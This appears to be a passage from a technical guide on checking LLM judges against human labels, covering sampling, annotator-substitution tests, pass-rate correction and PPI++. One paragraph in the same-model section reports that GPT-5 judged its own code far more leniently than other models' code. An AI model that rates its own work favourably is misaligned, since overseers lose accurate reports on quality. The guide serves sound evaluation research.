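Netflix has people keep checking its LLM judge after deployment, according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of a post on Netflix's technology blog. Netflix tested an AI system that writes hundreds of thousands of one-sentence explanations a week for its recommendations. An LLM judge passes or rejects each explanation and gives a reason, which the writing model can use to revise it. People rescore about 300 explanations a week and retune the judge if its verdicts drift from theirs. A person must also approve any change to the rubric.

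If the 300 are a random sample and 1 percent of the judge's verdicts are wrong, the reviewers have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error in a week. If only 0.1 percent are wrong, the chance is 26 percent. Weekly reviews can therefore catch a large change quickly but may take weeks to reveal a rare error.

Netflix discards doubtful explanations, which makes sense because a false alarm loses it only one sentence. At MagicSchool, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, so it makes sense to keep doubtful flags out of the main queue.

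Google published advice on auditing judges in October 2026. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports, it has three parts:

- Score the same output several times to see whether the judge is stable.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure such as kappa.
- Give each criterion its own judge, and have at least two models score the same output.

The second part is the most important, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Google also suggests that agreement between models can help detect declining quality without immediate human review. A sudden disagreement would be a useful warning, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that quality is holding up, because models share many errors.

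An undated Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, advises web developers to refine the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match people's, and then to test it on new inputs. MagicSchool reported its flag rates on the same 2,482 cases it had used to choose its rubrics and models, so the rates may be higher on new cases.

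## Checking a judge against human annotations

A judge may check claims well but rate usefulness badly, so a team has to compare its scores with human annotations separately at each scoring stage. Most papers that use an LLM judge report no such comparison. A useful comparison needs a suitable sample, annotators who label it independently, some labels held out until the end, and a measure that fits the type of score.

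### Designing the check

In the heat pump evaluation, the three stages need different labels and measures:

| Stage | What people do | What the team measures |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | Read each claim and its source, then label the claim | Share of supported claims that the judge passes, and share of unsupported claims that it fails |
| Checking instructions | Mark each instruction "met" or "not met" | The same two shares, for each instruction |
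| Rating clarity and usefulness | Score each report from 1 to 5 | Correlation with people, average difference from people, and people's agreement with each other |

A judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a pass-or-fail judge by the average of the two, called balanced accuracy. When bad outputs are rare, raw accuracy is high even for a judge that passes everything, and real judges can come close to doing so. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a test in which judges assessed feedback that 14 models wrote about 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted nearly all the good feedback but also much of the bad.

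If 10 percent of claims are unsupported, a random sample of 100 contains about ten, which is too few to estimate specificity well. The team can look for extra failures, as long as it weights the results afterwards. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, had a DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 5 judge 3,000 responses. The judges disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labeled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. Disagreements therefore made up half of the labeled sample but only 8.4 percent of all responses. After weighting, DeepSeek agreed with the researcher 91.4 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. Without weighting, agreement would have been about 77 percent. Only one person labeled the responses, so there is no way to tell how often a second person would have agreed with the labels.

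Two or more annotators solve that problem if they work separately. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of AI systems that refine hypotheses, two experts received the same prompt as the judge and worked without seeing its verdicts or each other's. The study counted an error only when both experts flagged it. This rule keeps doubtful errors out of the answer key, but it penalizes a judge for finding a real error that one expert missed.

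The team also needs labels that it hasn't used to improve the judge. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* recommends about 100 labeled examples for each type of failure, half of which should be passes. It puts 10 to 20 percent of them in the pool of examples for the prompt, uses 40 to 45 percent to adjust the prompt, and keeps the rest for a single final test. Sensitivity and specificity should both exceed 90 percent before that test.

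With 100 examples, the final test contains only about 22 passes and 22 failures. If the judge passes 20 of the 22 good outputs, its measured sensitivity is 91 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 71 to 99 percent. A test this small can reveal a poor judge, but the interval is too wide to confirm that a judge is good. In the heat pump evaluation, all claims from one report should stay in the same part of the split because they aren't independent.

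Small samples are common even when researchers check every stage. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used judges at three stages and compared them with people on 57, 30 and 30 items. At one stage, the judge and the human annotations agreed on 70 percent of 30 items, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 85 percent. The judge had accepted half of these items, which makes chance agreement 50 percent and kappa 0.4. At another stage, the study relied on the judge's average scores being close to people's, but close averages can hide errors on individual items.

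### The Alternative Annotator Test

No single level of agreement makes a judge good enough, because people agree much more on some tasks than on others. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether the judge would be a reasonable substitute for one more annotator. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
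2. For each item, measure how well the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and do the same for the person left out. With categories, the score is the share of remaining annotators who chose the same one. With numerical ratings, it depends on the distance from their ratings.
3. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does. Then calculate ρ_person, the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count toward both.
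4. Choose an allowance, ε, for the fact that people cost more. Use a t-test to check whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε.
5. Repeat for every annotator, and adjust for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The test statistic in step 4 is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is ρ_person − ρ_judge, n is the number of items, and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences.

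Suppose three professional editors rate the clarity of 100 heat pump reports. With the first editor left out, the judge is closer to the other two on 15 reports, the editor is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Then ρ_judge is 0.80, ρ_person is 0.85, and d̄ is 0.05. The standard deviation is 0.59, so with an allowance of 0.2,

t = (0.05 − 0.2) / (0.59 / √100) ≈ −2.5

The p-value is about 0.007, so the judge wins against this editor even after the adjustment for several tests. With an allowance of 0.15, the p-value is 0.047, which is above the maximum of 0.027 that the adjustment allows with three annotators, so the judge loses.

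Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts are the most expensive. A judge can therefore pass the comparison with experts even if it is somewhat worse than they are. A team that cares more about accuracy than cost should choose a smaller allowance before seeing the results.

To compare judges, the researchers average ρ_judge over all the annotators. A judge reaches the maximum value of 1 by always giving the majority label, or the mean for numerical ratings, even when the majority is wrong.

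### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The last two can't process images, so the researchers left them out of the tests on two datasets. The table shows how many models passed with a basic prompt.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
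| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Choose the better conversation | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Identify sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
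| CEBaB-S | Infer a review's star rating | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

Of the 56 combinations, 25 passed. No model passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the most cited evidence for LLM judges. But each expert had labeled only about 82 of its items, and most items had just two labels, so the judge often had to match a single person. Failing the test means that the evidence doesn't justify replacing an annotator, though the judge may still be as good as one.

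The prompt also affected the results. When the researchers added four labeled examples to it, two models beat more than half of the annotators on SummEval, on average over samples of 100 items.

The best reason to check each stage is that a model can pass on one criterion and fail on another. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and for consistency, the factual criterion. On skin lesions, every model passed for color but did poorly on shape. A team that validated only one criterion could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

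### When different people label different items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each person to label many items, so it doesn't work when each member of a large crowd labels only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement in the mixed group with agreement among the three human labels. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the judge may increase disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by at most 10 percent. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed group's alpha must exceed 0.56 by enough to rule out a lucky sample.

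The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompts, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35 percent) passed. When each model could use its best prompt, 47 percent passed, though choosing that prompt with the same labels somewhat inflates the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

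One image dataset had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass means little if the human annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that guessed at random could pass once human agreement fell below an alpha of 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and always reporting human agreement beside the result. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators, such as overlooking the difference between "may cut bills" and "will cut bills".

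### Correcting a pass rate

Even a judge that passes such a test can produce a pass rate that is too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects the rate with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

Let p be the raw pass rate, θ the true share of good outputs, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The false-positive rate is then 1 − q₀, and the formula for a pass-or-fail judge from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* becomes

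p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80 percent of the outputs from each of two agents. It passes 90 percent of the good outputs from both, but it catches more of agent A's bad outputs than agent B's:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 70% | 50% |
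| Calculation | (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) | (0.8 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) |
| Corrected pass rate | 83% | 75% |

Counting gives the same result for agent B. Out of 100 outputs, 75 are good, and the judge passes 67.5 of them. It also passes half of the 25 bad ones, or 12.5, so it passes 80 in total.

The raw score is too low for A and too high for B. If the team had measured the judge's error rates only on A's outputs and used them for both agents, B would also have received 83 percent. The same problem arises between stages, because the team can't infer from a specificity of 70 percent in claim checking how many broken instructions the judge catches.

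### Calibrating the judge for each candidate

When two candidates share one set of error rates, the corrected difference between them is

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For any judge better than chance, the denominator is between 0 and 1, so a shared correction widens the raw gap between candidates but can't change which one is ahead. If the judge has ranked the wrong candidate first, the correction makes the error larger.

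*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a case in which correcting a judge's scores made a comparison less accurate. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6 percent of biology questions correctly, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8 percent. Mistral Large judged their reasoning with the final answers removed. It passed 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's, so Gemma appeared to be 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49.

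Separate corrections removed the false certainty but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the correction divided by a number close to zero.

Another method, called PPI++, put Gemma 15 points ahead. It got the direction right but exaggerated the true lead of 5 points. PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

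estimate = human pass rate on labeled outputs + λ × (judge's pass rate on other outputs − judge's pass rate on labeled outputs)

The weight λ is small when the judge is poor, so the estimate then depends almost entirely on people.

The paper recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each candidate, with a confidence interval for the difference between candidates. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing a calibration across candidates, but one that includes zero doesn't make sharing safe. On math questions, the interval included zero and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Qwen 9 points ahead.

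Labeling every new candidate's outputs is expensive. AICET describes a cheaper approach, which trains a regression model on a limited amount of labeled data to estimate the judges' errors. On the student programs, this approach reduced the largest error in any estimate to 1.2 percent, half that of the best combination of judges. It still assumes that the new candidates' mistakes resemble the ones people have already labeled.

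### Uncertainty, and when people alone are more precise

A corrected score is less certain than the raw one, because the team has only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where n is the number of outputs the judge scores, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs with human labels.

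Suppose the judge scores 1,000 outputs from each agent in the earlier example, and people label another 100 good and 100 bad outputs from each. The raw score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. After correction, agent A scores 83 percent with a margin of 9.5 points, and agent B scores 75 percent with a margin of 14. The difference between them is 8 points, give or take 17, so the team can't tell which agent is better.

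The team would have done better by asking people to label 200 random outputs from agent A and reporting the result. That would have given a margin of about 5 points, while the corrected score would have had a margin of 8.5 points even with an unlimited number of judged outputs.

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, at q, the corrected judge beats the same number of human labels only when

θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

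This assumes a large random sample of human labels and unlimited judging. A judge with q below about 85 percent never meets the condition, and one with q at 90 percent meets it only if the true pass rate is between 17 and 83 percent. In the heat pump example, 85 percent of cited claims are supported, so even a judge at the usual 90 percent target would give a less precise average than people alone.

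Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this scale, using votes from Chatbot Arena. None of them beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini beat human labels alone. A judge that doesn't is still useful if the team needs a verdict on every output, for example to find the unsupported claims in a report, because a random sample of human labels only estimates how many there are.

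PPI++ avoids much of the loss in precision by giving a poor judge's scores little weight, but it requires the labeled outputs to have the same mix of good and bad as the rest. The 1978 formula works without that match, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. A team can therefore use that formula on a sample with equal numbers of passes and failures, but would need to weight the sample to avoid biasing the PPI++ estimate.

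Neither method can make up for a lack of failures. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the titles that AI systems recommend exist in a catalog. For one catalog, it estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected scores were negative. A team with so few failures should find more before correcting its scores.

### Using one model to write and judge

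Hamel Husain, a consultant on AI evaluation, argues in *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025) that using the same model is usually fine, because judging is a different task from writing and a judge's value depends on how well it matches human labels. Husain recommends narrow yes-or-no judges with high sensitivity and specificity on a held-out set. If a judge doesn't meet that standard, the team should try another model, but adding a new provider takes work that may be unnecessary.

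The argument is convincing for a team that wants to monitor one product. If people label that product's outputs, the measured specificity already reflects any leniency the judge shows toward its own model, so the team can correct for it. A different judge model offers no advantage if its measured error rates are worse.

It's less convincing for comparisons between models. GPT-5's specificity as a judge of code was 62 percent for its own work and 98 percent for unrelated models' work, so a held-out set made up mostly of other models' code would have made GPT-5 look like an excellent judge. The team would need enough failures from each candidate to measure specificity for each one separately, and would need new labels after a major update.

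In Willison's (2024) summary of Husain's method, the judge has to match the labels of one domain expert rather than many, because this keeps the scores consistent. The expert decides whether each output achieved the desired result and explains why, instead of choosing a score from 1 to 5. This gives the judge a clear target and works well when the expert is responsible for the product's standards. But agreement with one expert doesn't show whether other experts or users would agree. Usefulness is also a matter of opinion, even if the expert only answers yes or no.

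### When people disagree

One objection is that human labels are too unreliable to test a judge, because people disagree with each other and are inconsistent on complex tasks. How to answer this objection depends on whether the question being judged has a correct answer.

When annotators disagree about a factual item, the team should find the correct answer. If two annotators disagree about whether a source supports "40 decibels", each can point to the sentence they relied on, and a heating engineer can decide whether the figure applies to the same model and distance. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators don't disagree or that a fixed procedure has already settled their disagreements. Without such a procedure, their correction counts every human mistake as an error by the judge. The team should still report how often the annotators initially disagreed, because that shows how difficult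 the items were.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* advises reducing the votes of three or more experts to a majority label. Majority voting is a reasonable shortcut for facts, though evidence should override the vote. For subjective scores, it hides how much the experts' opinions vary.

Some apparent disagreement comes from the form of the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes real differences of interpretation from careless mistakes and from the effect of forcing a single choice when several seem reasonable. Suppose readers and a judge all consider the same 40 of 100 reports borderline on usefulness. If readers choose "no" when in doubt and the judge chooses "yes", they will disagree on those 40 reports despite seeing them the same way. Asking for every reasonable answer, or adding a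 "maybe" option with clear instructions, would reveal that they agree.

The choice of validation method can affect which judge a team selects. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models at rating toxic comments. The judge chosen with the usual validation methods performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen with a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

For subjective scores, the team should report the spread of ratings and who gave them. Heating engineers might give a report 5 for clarity while owners with no technical training give it 2. A judge that gives it 4 is closer to the engineers, but it should match the owners because the user asked for a report that owners could understand.

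Testing against all annotators at once can hide such differences. Omar and colleagues examined annotators' safety ratings of chatbot conversations, dividing the annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed against every group separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx annotators.
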